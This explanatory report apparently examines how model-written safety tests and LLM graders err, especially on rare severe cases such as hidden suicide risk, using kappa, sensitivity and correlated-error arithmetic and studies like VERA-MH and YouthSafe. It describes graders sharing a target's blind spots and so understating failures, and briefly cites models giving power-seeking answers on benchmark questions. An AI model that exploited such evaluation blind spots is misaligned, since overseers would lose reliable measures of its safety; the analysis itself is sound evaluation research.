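# Errors in Model-Generated Safety Tests and Where They Concentrate: The High-Severity Cases

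## How language models write, label and grade safety tests

A safety test for an AI system consists of a set of cases and a rule for deciding whether each answer is acceptable. Each case is a message or conversation that could draw out a harmful answer. Developers run a chatbot through the cases and publish the share of acceptable answers, often in a system card, the document released with a new model. People used to write the cases and judge the answers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of both, so one model may write the test, another take it and another grade it.

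The generator is the model that writes the test cases or plays the user. The target is the system whose safety the test measures. The grader, often called an LLM judge in the literature, is the model that decides whether the target's response was safe. Generators and graders both make mistakes. A test of a mental-health chatbot may include hundreds of conversations about stress at work but only a few with someone close to suicide. Those few make up the severe stratum, the cases where a wrong response could cause serious harm. If the generator's or grader's mistakes are concentrated there, a dangerous system can get a good score.

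Models were already doing much of this work by 2024. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published test collections) from machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. It found model-generated items in 31.2% of them and model graders in 17.1%. Model-written material seems to have been more common in safety benchmarks. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, an audit from October 2024, estimated that 45% of the safety benchmarks listed in the SafetyPrompts database included it.

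### From model-written questions to simulated users

Model-written safety tests usually trace back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the paper's datasets as Advanced AI Risk. It contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as whether a model is inclined to seek wealth or power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and a language model wrote the rest. One call to the model produced a question, and a separate call picked the answer that would reveal the trait. That answer then served as the answer key. Crowd workers spot-checked the output.

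The dataset held human-written and model-written questions on the same traits, so the 2024 audit could compare them. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of the time, gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. That was the widest gap, but the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. The auditors also found incorrect answer keys, missing answer choices and options that gave hints. The human-written questions were no better on quality, scoring slightly lower than the model-written ones (7.2 against 8.1 out of 10), though the grader was also a model. The gap fell to two or three percentage points when the auditors used a newer generator, but only after they had also steered it towards the topics the human writers had chosen.

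So it is hard to say which set was right about Haiku, but the audit does show that two sets of questions with the same name and nearly opposite results had passed spot checks. Someone who checks questions one at a time can catch a bad question but has no way to notice that a topic is missing from the whole set.

Those questions were about a model's own inclinations, and nobody in them was in danger. Later tools test whole conversations. Building such a test by hand means constructing an environment, running the models, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. Anthropic's *Petri open source auditing* presented a tool in October 2025 that automates much of this work. Two months later, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that takes a description of one behaviour, invents scenarios for it, runs them on a target model and scores the transcripts. In May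 2026, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company connected the two tools and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Specialists have built similar pipelines for single risks. For example, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide.

### Why developers use models for this

The first reasons to generate safety tests with a language model are speed and cost. Gupta and colleagues conceived, refined and generated four sets of tests, and ran them on 16 models, in a few days. Writing tests by hand takes researchers far longer. Handwritten tests also become less useful over time because their questions can leak into the training data of later models, whereas a generator can replace them with new ones.

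There are further reasons to use language models for crisis tests. Belli and colleagues considered paying people to pretend to be suicidal users but decided against it because it raises ethical questions, is expensive and does not scale. Fixed scripts cannot react to what the chatbot has just written. Real transcripts would be realistic, but conversations with people in crisis are extremely private.

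Real transcripts are also scarce. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. A generator can produce as many as its operator requests, but the case for using one is strongest where there are the fewest real examples to check its output against.

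### One case through the pipeline

The details differ from developer to developer, but most pipelines have the same stages. An invented case shows what happens at each.

Someone first writes a specification that lists the types of risk, the levels of severity and the number of cases wanted for each combination. For the conversation tests of Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026, Anthropic's policy experts described the persona, objectives and tactics of each simulated user. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the generator receives a rule, a character sketch, a subject area and a block of text that sets the severity. An entry in a specification might read "suicide, high severity, indirect signs only", and real tests contain similar entries. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a group of ambiguous self-harm prompts that includes indirect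 expressions of distress, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on conversations in which the user's intent is typically not clear from any single message.

The generator then writes the case, in which a 61-year-old man, widowed in the spring, wants help wording a note to his sister, who is going to take his dog. Over five messages he mentions that he has given his tools to a neighbour, asks what papers a bank needs to pass on an account, and says he feels calmer than he has in months. He never mentions suicide. In some pipelines the generator writes all of this in advance. In *FIGS* it writes a role of 250 to 450 words and a plan for five turns, and a different model plays the user from that plan.

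The choice of that second model can matter a lot. Gupta and colleagues had four models run the same scenarios against a normal target and one instructed to behave oddly. When the odd trait was increasing peppiness, conversations run by GPT-5 separated the two targets by about one point on a ten-point scale, compared with about six for the other models.

An automatic filter comes next. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which tests emotional support, two independent judge models screen every scenario and reject those that contain implausible details, repeat an earlier scenario or push the target towards particular advice. The 2024 audit proposed a filter that discards any question scoring below 7 out of 10 on criteria that include relevance to the harmful behaviour. The widower scenario could score poorly under such a filter because,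 on the surface, he is running errands.

Some pipelines use one model at several of these stages. *FIGS* uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to draft, refine and audit the scenarios. This makes correlated errors more likely. These are mistakes that two models, or two copies of the same model, tend to make on the same cases, so neither catches the other's. If a generator has learned a false picture of how suicidal people talk, an auditor that has learned the same picture will approve the result.

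If the widower's case passes the filter, the pipeline attaches the severity from the specification as the answer key. This intended label, here "high", records what someone asked the generator for. In the cheapest pipelines, nobody reads the finished text to check that the label fits. When experts read the text and label it themselves, their verdict is the reference label.

The target now answers. It sees only the user's messages, not the plan behind them. It drafts a warm note to the sister, suggests sending the dog's blanket along, and lists the papers the bank will want, but it does not ask the man how he is.

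The grader receives the transcript and usually a rubric. Gupta and colleagues have their grader score each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and they count a score of 7 or more as an occurrence. Other graders simply label the transcript safe or unsafe. The widower's transcript is hard to grade because it contains no harmful sentence, and the target failed by not asking a question it should have asked.

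Finally, the pipeline averages the verdicts, and the result depends on whether it averages over messages or whole conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, gives the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. Anthropic gives the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. A conversation with five replies, one of them harmful, would score 80% on the first measure and zero on the second.

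Scores also depend on whether a test uses single messages or whole conversations. Without the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.3% on single messages about suicide and self-harm and 60% (±14 points) on whole conversations. With those instructions, its conversation score rose to 94%.

### Four points of failure

A severe case can go wrong in this pipeline at four points.

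*Omission* means the case never reaches the target. The generator may refuse to write it or may write only the familiar kinds of crisis, or the filter may throw it out. Gupta and colleagues pass the description of the behaviour from stage to stage partly to prevent refusals.

*Drift* means that the generator writes a milder or more obvious case than the one specified, which makes the test easier to pass. The widower might become a man moving to a flat that does not allow dogs, in which case a helpful note to the sister is the right answer. Or he might open by saying he wants to die, which almost any current chatbot will recognise.

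*Mislabelling* means that the text is sound but the answer key is wrong. If a second model assigns the labels, it may treat the text as a list of errands and label it "low". A target model then gets credit if it fails to ask about suicide, and may lose marks for overreacting if it does ask. Drift usually produces a wrong label too, because the pipeline copies the label from the request. The two errors are still worth distinguishing, because a mislabelled case needs only a correct label, while a softened case needs new text to make it severe again.

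*Misgrading* means that the text and label are both right but the grader's verdict on the response is wrong. The grader can be too strict or too lenient. Anthropic describes its grading of single harmful requests as deliberately conservative, and many of the responses it flagged actively discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail. Such strict grading lowers a score, while a lenient grader raises it and would pass the reply to the widower.

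Misgrading is the easiest of the four errors to investigate, because a clinician can reread the transcript. Drift and mislabelling also leave a text to check. Omission does not, so an auditor can find it only by comparing the finished test set with the specification or with real crises.

### Measuring agreement with experts

Researchers find these errors by comparing a model's labels or verdicts with those of experts. Two common measures treat the experts' judgments as correct. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses, or severe cases, that the model identifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for safe responses, or mild cases. A grader that marks every response as safe has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

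Other measures treat the raters as equals, which is the natural choice for comparing one clinician with another. Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. Some of that is luck, as two people who both answer "safe" most of the time will often coincide without reading anything. Cohen's kappa removes the luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer, then

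kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure based on disagreement, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with more than two raters, with missing ratings and with ordered scales, where confusing "mild" with "severe" should count for more than confusing "mild" with "moderate".

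The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from differences between raters or noise. It therefore tends to fall when the cases are similar. Clinicians who score only severe cases can get a lower figure than they would on a mixed set, even if they disagree no more about each case.

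Kappa has a related weakness when one category is rare. In the table, an expert and a grader each judge two invented sets of 100 responses and disagree on eight in each set.

| | Unsafe responses rare | Unsafe responses common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark unsafe | 1 | 46 |
| Only the expert marks unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the grader marks unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Both mark safe | 91 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
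| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity of the grader | 20% | 92% |
| Specificity of the grader | 96% | 92% |

In the set with few unsafe responses, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so the observed 92% is only slightly better than chance. The low kappa is a fair warning here, because the grader missed four of the five unsafe responses despite the high raw agreement.

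But a low kappa can also be misleading. With so few unsafe responses, one or two of them can change kappa a lot. If the pair had agreed on three of the five instead of one, kappa would have been 0.58, and if they had agreed on none, it would have been slightly negative. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in court judgments, reports a real example. On one scale, its two annotators gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11.

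Safety labels are often this lopsided. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement next to alpha and kappa, so that readers can tell inconsistent graders from an effect of how the statistics are calculated. For the severe stratum, these measures are not quite enough, because they don't distinguish a grader that misses unsafe responses from one that raises false alarms. Sensitivity does, provided that the study also reports the number of truly unsafe responses behind it, which is five in the first column of the table.

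## How errors in a few severe cases distort a measured safety rate

A safety test reports how many responses the grader marked as unsafe. That count leaves out the unsafe responses the grader passed, and it includes the safe ones it flagged by mistake. If sensitivity and specificity describe how well the grader sorts unsafe responses from safe ones, then

measured failure rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

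The same grader can overstate one target's failure rate and understate another's. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. If 100 of a target's 1,000 responses are unsafe, the grader flags 70 of them and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so the measured failure rate is 16% instead of 10%. If 400 of another target's 1,000 responses are unsafe, the grader flags 280 of them and 60 of the 600 safe ones, so the measured rate is 34% instead of 40%.

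Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a grader with these error rates as their running example. (They write the formula for the share of correct answers, so what they call specificity is sensitivity here.) For this grader the two kinds of error cancel out at a true failure rate of 25%. In general they cancel at

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)].

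The measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it. A target may fail rarely on mild cases and often on severe ones, so the same grader can overstate the target's failure rate on mild cases and understate it on severe ones.

### Mild and severe cases in one average

Graders are also better at some cases than at others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that an evaluation can become biased or unstable when the grader's performance varies across the test set. In theory, the remedy is to apply the formula to each stratum separately, using that stratum's true rate, sensitivity and specificity. The overall measured rate is then the average of the results, weighted by each stratum's share of the cases. Here is an invented test with 1,000 responses.

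| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Truly unsafe | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Safe but flagged | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| True failure rate | 2.0% | 30% | 3.4% |
| Measured failure rate | 2.7% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Sensitivity of the grader | 89% | 47% | 71% |

The test's overall figure matches the experts' exactly because the grader's errors cancel out. It missed ten unsafe responses, eight of them in severe cases, and wrongly flagged ten safe ones, nine of them in mild cases. Comparing the overall figures would therefore not reveal that the target fails in severe cases nearly twice as often as the test indicates.

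An average can also hide errors in the answer key for severe cases. Suppose that 98% of the 950 mild cases have valid labels but only 60% of the 50 severe ones do. Then 931 + 30 = 961 labels are valid, or 96.1% overall, which most developers would be happy to publish. Yet the severe cases make up 5% of the set and have 20 of the 39 invalid labels. Even if every severe label were wrong, overall validity would still be 93.1%.

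A spot check is unlikely to help much. A reviewer who draws 100 cases at random will see about five severe cases, two of them mislabeled, and about two mislabeled mild cases. Four errors in 100 look like ordinary noise. The reviewer would have to split the errors by severity to notice that they are concentrated in the severe cases, and five severe cases are too few for a usable estimate.

### The direction depends on the kind of error

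Faulty cases can push a measured rate up or down. If a target misses 20% of real emergencies, and only 60 of the 100 cases a test labels as emergencies are sound, the target misses 12 of those 60. The measured miss rate then depends on what is wrong with the other 40.

If the generator made the 40 cases too obvious, with the user announcing an overdose in the first line, the target might miss only 2% of them. That adds 0.8 misses on average, for a measured miss rate of 12.8%. If the 40 cases are really mild, the target may rightly give 90% of them a lower urgency. Those 36 correct answers count as misses under the answer key, which raises the measured rate to 48%.

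A test with both faults can give the right miss rate by accident. With 32 cases that are too obvious and 8 that are actually mild, the expected number of misses is 12 + 0.6 + 7.2, or just under 20, so the miss rate is about right even though two-fifths of the cases are bad. A plausible result, or one that matches an earlier test, is therefore weak evidence that the cases are sound.

The 48% also depends on an answer key that requires urgent action. Many chatbot tests measure only whether the response was harmful, so a softened case is easy to pass and raises the score.

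Errors among the mild cases can also distort the severe stratum when a model sorts existing texts by severity instead of writing them to order. Suppose 1,000 texts include 50 emergencies. The labelling model finds 40 of them but also labels 19 of the 950 mild texts (2%) as emergencies, so almost a third of the 59 labelled emergencies are mild. The target misses 8 of the 40 real emergencies, a miss rate of 20%. It also rightly gives a lower urgency to about 17 of the 19 mild texts, but these count as misses too, which raises its measured miss rate to 42%. The distortion grows as real emergencies become rarer, and in real traffic they are much rarer than one in twenty.

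Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show that if researchers check a useful medical test against an imperfect reference, and the two make errors independently, the test's sensitivity will look too low unless the reference never raises a false alarm. If label errors were likewise independent of the target's errors, bad labels would make the target look worse at spotting emergencies than it is, which is safer than making it look better.

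### When the grader shares the target's blind spots

Errors by language models are correlated, as are errors by medical tests. Statisticians call this conditional dependence because the test results remain related even among people who all have the disease.

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give a formula for it from a 1985 paper by Vacek. If two tests have sensitivities S₁ and S₂, then for a patient who is ill

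probability that both detect the disease = S₁ × S₂ + c

probability that only the second test detects it = (1 − S₁) × S₂ − c.

Here c is the covariance between the two results, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the tests tend to miss the same people.

The formula also applies to a safety test, with the target as the first test and the grader as the second. The target has to detect a danger to respond to it, and the grader has to detect the same danger to see that the target missed it. If we assume for simplicity that the grader never flags a good response, the measured failure rate is the second expression, and each point of covariance lowers it by one point.

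Suppose a target overlooks the danger in 20 of 100 severe cases, and two graders each recognise it in 80. The first grader's misses are independent of the target's, so it catches 16 of the 20 failures and the test reports a failure rate of 16%. The second grader has learned a concept of crisis similar to the target's, and 12 of its 20 misses are cases the target also missed. It catches only 8 failures, so the test reports 8%. The covariance between the second grader's misses and the target's is 0.08. It could be as high as 0.16, in which case both would overlook exactly the same cases and the measured failure rate would be zero. A validation study that measured only how often each grader recognises danger would score both at 80%.

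Labelling errors can have the same effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of cases, while the reference test detects only 50% but never raises a false alarm. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among people who are ill, the new test appears to detect 96% of cases, because patients whom both tests miss are counted as healthy and drop out of the calculation. In a safety test, subtle emergencies that a labelling model mistakes for mild cases drop out of the severe stratum in the same way, and the target may well handle those cases worst.

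In medicine, severity is a common source of dependence between tests. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of an intestinal parasite. A heavily infected patient has more parasites in the stool, so a technician at a microscope is more likely to see one, and any other test that works better on severe infections will tend to succeed on the same patient. The analogy with conversations is imperfect, because a crisis is easier to recognise in text when the user talks about it openly, and someone in great danger may barely mention it. The widower who was giving away his dog is a severe case that is hard to recognise, and a target and a grader that rely on explicit words would both miss him.

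*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. The correlation was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the grader's were marked correct. It underestimated the accuracy of models more accurate than the grader.

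Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. If the errors of the target and the grader in the example above had the same correlation, the measured failure rate would be 12.6%, compared with 16% for independent errors and a true rate of 20%. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.21 describes pairs of graders, not a grader and its target.

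Adding graders helps less when they share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Shared mistakes can also make an independent grader look less accurate than it is. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated groups of three or four observers with no error-free reference, and used a standard method that infers the truth from the pattern of their agreement. The method usually underestimated the error rates of observers who shared mistakes, and it overestimated those of any independent observer. A developer who drops the grader that most often disagrees with the rest may be dropping the only one that detects the missing cases.

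Shared errors do not always make the target look better than it is. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) shows that the direction of the bias depends on how common the condition is. If a test and a reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and their errors are moderately dependent, the test's sensitivity looks too low when the condition is rare and too high when it is common. With a correlation of 0.5, the formulas give an apparent sensitivity of 65% when 5% of the cases are severe, and 84% when half of them are. At 5%, the reference's false alarms far outnumber its correct detections, and this outweighs the effect of the severe cases that both miss. Overestimation is therefore a bigger concern in test sets that consist mostly of severe cases, which is what developers ask a generator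 for when they want to test crises.

The effect may also be modest. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies involving imperfect diagnostic tests* (2016) simulated hidden factors that influence two tests. The bias from ignoring the resulting dependence was generally small, even when the hidden factor had a moderate effect. Dependence is greatest when the factor is yes-or-no and affects both tests very strongly. Whether the user names the danger outright could be such a factor, but the formulas can't establish that.

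### Failure rates below the error rate

Grader errors matter more as the target gets safer. Suppose a target fails in 1% of cases and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 1,000 responses, the grader flags 9 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 20 of the safe ones, so the measured failure rate is 2.9% and about two-thirds of the flagged responses are safe. If the developer then reduces the true failure rate to 0.1%, the measured rate falls to 2.1%, close to the 2% that a perfect target would score. This tenfold improvement changes the result by less than a percentage point, and chance alone often produces a difference that large in a test of this size.

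A faulty answer key sets a similar floor on the failure rate, and the further below it a target scores, the more of the key's errors it must share. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 39 invalid labels, suppose that each case has two possible answers and the key has the wrong one in those 39. A perfect target disagrees with the key 39 times and gets a failure rate of 3.9%. A target with a failure rate of 1% disagrees with the key only 10 times, so it must have given the wrong answer in at least 29 of the 39.

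*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily people can trick models into giving harmful answers in ten countries and languages. Its grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses and disagreed on 17.1%. According to the grader, the safest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave in to only 2.8% of the attacks. If the grader were also wrong about 17.1% of Sonnet's responses, at most 2.8 points of that could be false alarms, because it flagged only 2.8% of the responses as harmful. At least 14.3 points would be harmful answers it had missed, so Sonnet's true rate would be at least 14.3%.

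That is probably not the case. Most of Sonnet's responses were presumably refusals, which are easy to grade, and some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes, since each country had only one annotator. But the agreement figure comes from a sample that pools many models, so it cannot show whether Sonnet's rate is nearer 3% or 14%. Running the formula backwards can give an estimate of the true rate, but only with error rates that fit the target and stratum.

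### Severity weights

A developer may decide that a missed heart attack should count for more than a poor answer about a cold. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, built this into a test called CSEDB. It has 2,069 clinical questions, which 32 specialist physicians developed and reviewed, and each question has a weight from 1 to 5 according to its clinical risk. The total score is

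(sum of weight × score) / (sum of weights).

Weighting brings the score closer to what matters, but it magnifies errors in the severe stratum by the same factor. In the set of 950 mild and 50 severe cases, weighting mild cases at 1 and severe cases at 5 raises the severe stratum's share of the total weight from 5% to 21%. One wrong verdict on a severe case then moves the score by 0.42 percentage points instead of 0.1. Weighted by severity, the validity of the labels drops from 96.1% to 90.1%, and the severe stratum accounts for 84% of the error instead of about half. Anyone who adopts such weights therefore needs better severe labels than before.

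Wang and colleagues tested six models on CSEDB and found that average scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios (levels 4 and 5) than in the others. The expected number of undetected failures in a stratum is the number of cases times the target's failure rate times the share of unsafe responses the grader misses. If the grader is also at its worst on severe cases, the last two factors are both high for those cases, as in the table above.

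The 13.3% drop calls for caution, partly because the grader, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the six models under test. Physicians checked its verdicts on 411 criteria, all from oncology. Its agreement with them was 0.601 on a 0-to-1 scale that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, close to the physicians' average of 0.625 with one another. Wang and colleagues do not break this agreement down by risk level, so a grader that is harsher on high-risk answers could account for part of the drop. The ranking also involves a commercial interest, since the best-scoring model comes from Medlinker, the first author's employer. The drop seems plausible, but CSEDB cannot show whether the grader's errors are also concentrated in the high-risk cases.

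### Do the rankings survive?

The usual defence of imperfect labels is that they affect every target alike. There is good mathematics behind it. Rearranged, the formula at the start of this section reads

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every target, and does better than chance, the measured rate rises linearly with the true rate. The targets stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6.

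Choi and colleagues tested this on their own results by running 1,000 simulations in which they flipped labels at random, at rates based on the disagreements between grader and annotators. They also tried higher rates. The rankings hardly changed, with a mean rank correlation with the original order between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. The wide gaps between models helped, since the success rate of the attacks ranged from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. Label errors would more easily change the ranking in a test of several models that all fail between 1% and 3% of the time.

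Choi and colleagues note that their simulations do not rule out systematic bias. Random flips are independent of the model being tested, so they cannot reproduce the bias of a grader that shares blind spots with one of the models being tested. Two of the alternative graders in the same study, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, may share errors. On the attack prompts, they agreed with each other (kappa 0.84) more than either did with the human annotators (0.59 and 0.69).

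A grader's accuracy can also vary from one target to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the slope of that line, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for two small models answering exam questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, the slopes in mathematics were fairly close, at 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5. In biology they were 0.09 and 0.38, so the grader could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction that assumed equal slopes ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

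A difference like that can reverse a safety ranking. The target from earlier fails in 20 of 100 severe cases, but the grader shares most of its blind spots and reports a failure rate of 8%. A second target, from another company, fails in 12 of the 100. Its mistakes are unlike the grader's, so the grader catches 80% of them and reports 9.6%, which makes the more dangerous target rank as safer.

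## Generation experiments: what models omit or soften when asked for dangerous cases

Researchers have to compare what they asked for with what they received to tell whether a generator leaves out or softens severe cases. Two projects kept records of both, one on young people's use of chatbots and the other on users at risk of suicide.

### Risk types that models refused to write

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of harmful exchanges between chatbots and young users. It lists 91 types of risk, from relying on a chatbot to interpret a relationship to simulated child abuse. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 shared 344 of their own conversations, but these included only 66 of the types. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each type and DeepSeek R1 turn them into short dialogues.

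They obtained usable dialogues for 78 types. The 13 gaps have two causes. About half of the missing types concern a company's practices, such as training on identifiable children's data or having an inadequate privacy policy, and no dialogue could show them. The models refused to write the others. Yu and colleagues name six:

- a chatbot starting abusive sexual interactions
- a chatbot facilitating simulated child abuse
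- a chatbot helping a user to generate child sexual exploitation
- a chatbot generating hateful or discriminatory speech
- a chatbot helping a user to generate hate speech
- a teenager using a chatbot to generate violent content

(The list of company practices has seven entries, but one appears twice, so the two lists name only 12 different types.)

If every type counts equally, the pipeline covered 86% of the list, and more than 90% of the types that a dialogue can express. But three of the six refused types involve sexual abuse, so the synthetic cases cannot test a target on those. Yu and colleagues chose not to write the missing dialogues by hand or trick the models into writing them, mainly for ethical reasons. The gap may also have weakened the risk detector they trained on the data. It did comparatively badly on misuse by users, a category that includes generating child abuse material,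 and they suggest a shortage of examples was the reason.

A different generator might have left more gaps. The researchers chose DeepSeek R1 to generate the dialogues because it refused less often than the alternatives in their own tests, especially on grooming, self-harm and inappropriate romance.

All six refused types would require the model to write prohibited material, such as hate speech or a scene of abuse. But the same pipeline produced 890 usable snippets about self-harm, grooming and mental health, so refusals do not simply depend on how much danger the user is in. A model has little reason to refuse to write a case in which a widower asks which papers his bank needs, because the question breaks no content rule, however much danger he is in.

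The model could still write the groomer badly, and the checks in this study would probably not have caught that. Three models voted on whether each snippet showed the intended type of risk, and their verdicts agreed well with those of three researchers (kappa 0.82 on 1,720 snippets). But they voted only yes or no, and the list of risk types has no levels of severity, so a mild case of grooming would pass as easily as a severe one.

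### Simulated users who seem less at risk than requested

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, did check severity, by comparing VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test with simulated users, with the judgment of clinicians. Clinicians first wrote ten user profiles for the test. Each profile specified the user's level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and how openly the user talks about it. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played all ten users in conversations with three chatbots, for a total of 90 conversations.

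Six clinicians employed by Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, rated the conversations. Three of them read each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. They rated the chatbot's conduct and then the simulated user's risk and disclosure, going only by the text. The ratings of the simulated user can serve as reference labels for the levels in the prompt. The researchers left out one clinician who had helped to write the profiles and the one conversation in which the model refused to play its role.

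| | Suicide risk | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Levels compared | 4 | 3 |
| Clinician ratings | 208 | 178 |
| Same as the prompt | 149 (71.6%) | 65 (36.5%) |
| Lower than the prompt | 53 | 55 |
| Higher than the prompt | 6 | 58 |
| Mismatches of one level only | 55 of 59 | 88 of 113 |

Random labels would match the prompted risk level between a quarter and a third of the time, so the models clearly followed that instruction to some extent. When the clinicians disagreed with the prompted level, they nearly always saw less risk. About one rating in four was lower than the prompted level, and only one in 35 was higher.

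The published totals do not show whether this was worst for users at immediate risk. All 53 lower ratings must come from profiles with at least some risk, since "none" is the lowest rating. Under the VERA-MH rubric, the chatbot should urge a user at immediate risk to be with another person and to get away from any means of suicide. These requirements no longer apply if the simulated user seems to be at lower risk. The grader sees only the conversation and not the profile, so it cannot detect that the case was meant to be harder.

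The disclosure result is worse, with labels matching only 36.5% of the time. Random labels would match about a third of the time, since there are three levels. The instruction to be open or guarded seems to have had almost no effect that clinicians could see. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces confidence in the test, because users who disclose little are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

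The 53 lower ratings may not all be softened cases. A user who is at high risk but hides it, as the widower does, should seem less at risk in the conversation, so a clinician's lower rating might mean that the model portrayed the user accurately. Some mismatches may also reflect differences between clinicians rather than faults in the text. Comparing the risk ratings for open and guarded profiles would help to separate these explanations, and Spring Health has published the ratings and conversations needed to do this.

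Another result suggests that the danger was usually easy to see. In the clinicians' ratings, the chatbots failed to flag a possible risk only 4 times out of 270, though 144 of the 270 ratings faulted them for not establishing whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. The few misses may mean that the chatbots are good at noticing risk, but they could also mean that the simulated users gave clear signals whether or not the prompt asked for them.

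### How the grader did on the same conversations

The clinicians agreed fairly well about the chatbots' conduct, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. They gave different ratings about a quarter of the time, and in the most common disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

GPT-4o, the main grader, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority verdict. This does not mean it is more reliable than a clinician, because the majority verdict of three clinicians is more stable than the verdict of one. When Bentley and colleagues added the grader to the clinicians as another rater, the alpha was 0.76, practically the same as for the clinicians alone. Three other graders had alphas between 0.77 and 0.82 with the majority verdict.

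The sensitivity results are less reassuring. The majority found a high potential for harm in 106 of the 450 verdicts (five for each conversation). Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82 of these (77.4%) and GPT-5.2 caught 90 (84.9%), with the other two graders in between. Sonnet 4.5 also had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians, at 0.82 against 0.78 for GPT-5.2. That difference is well within the margin of error, but a developer who chose a grader by overall agreement would have picked the one that missed the largest number of high-harm cases.

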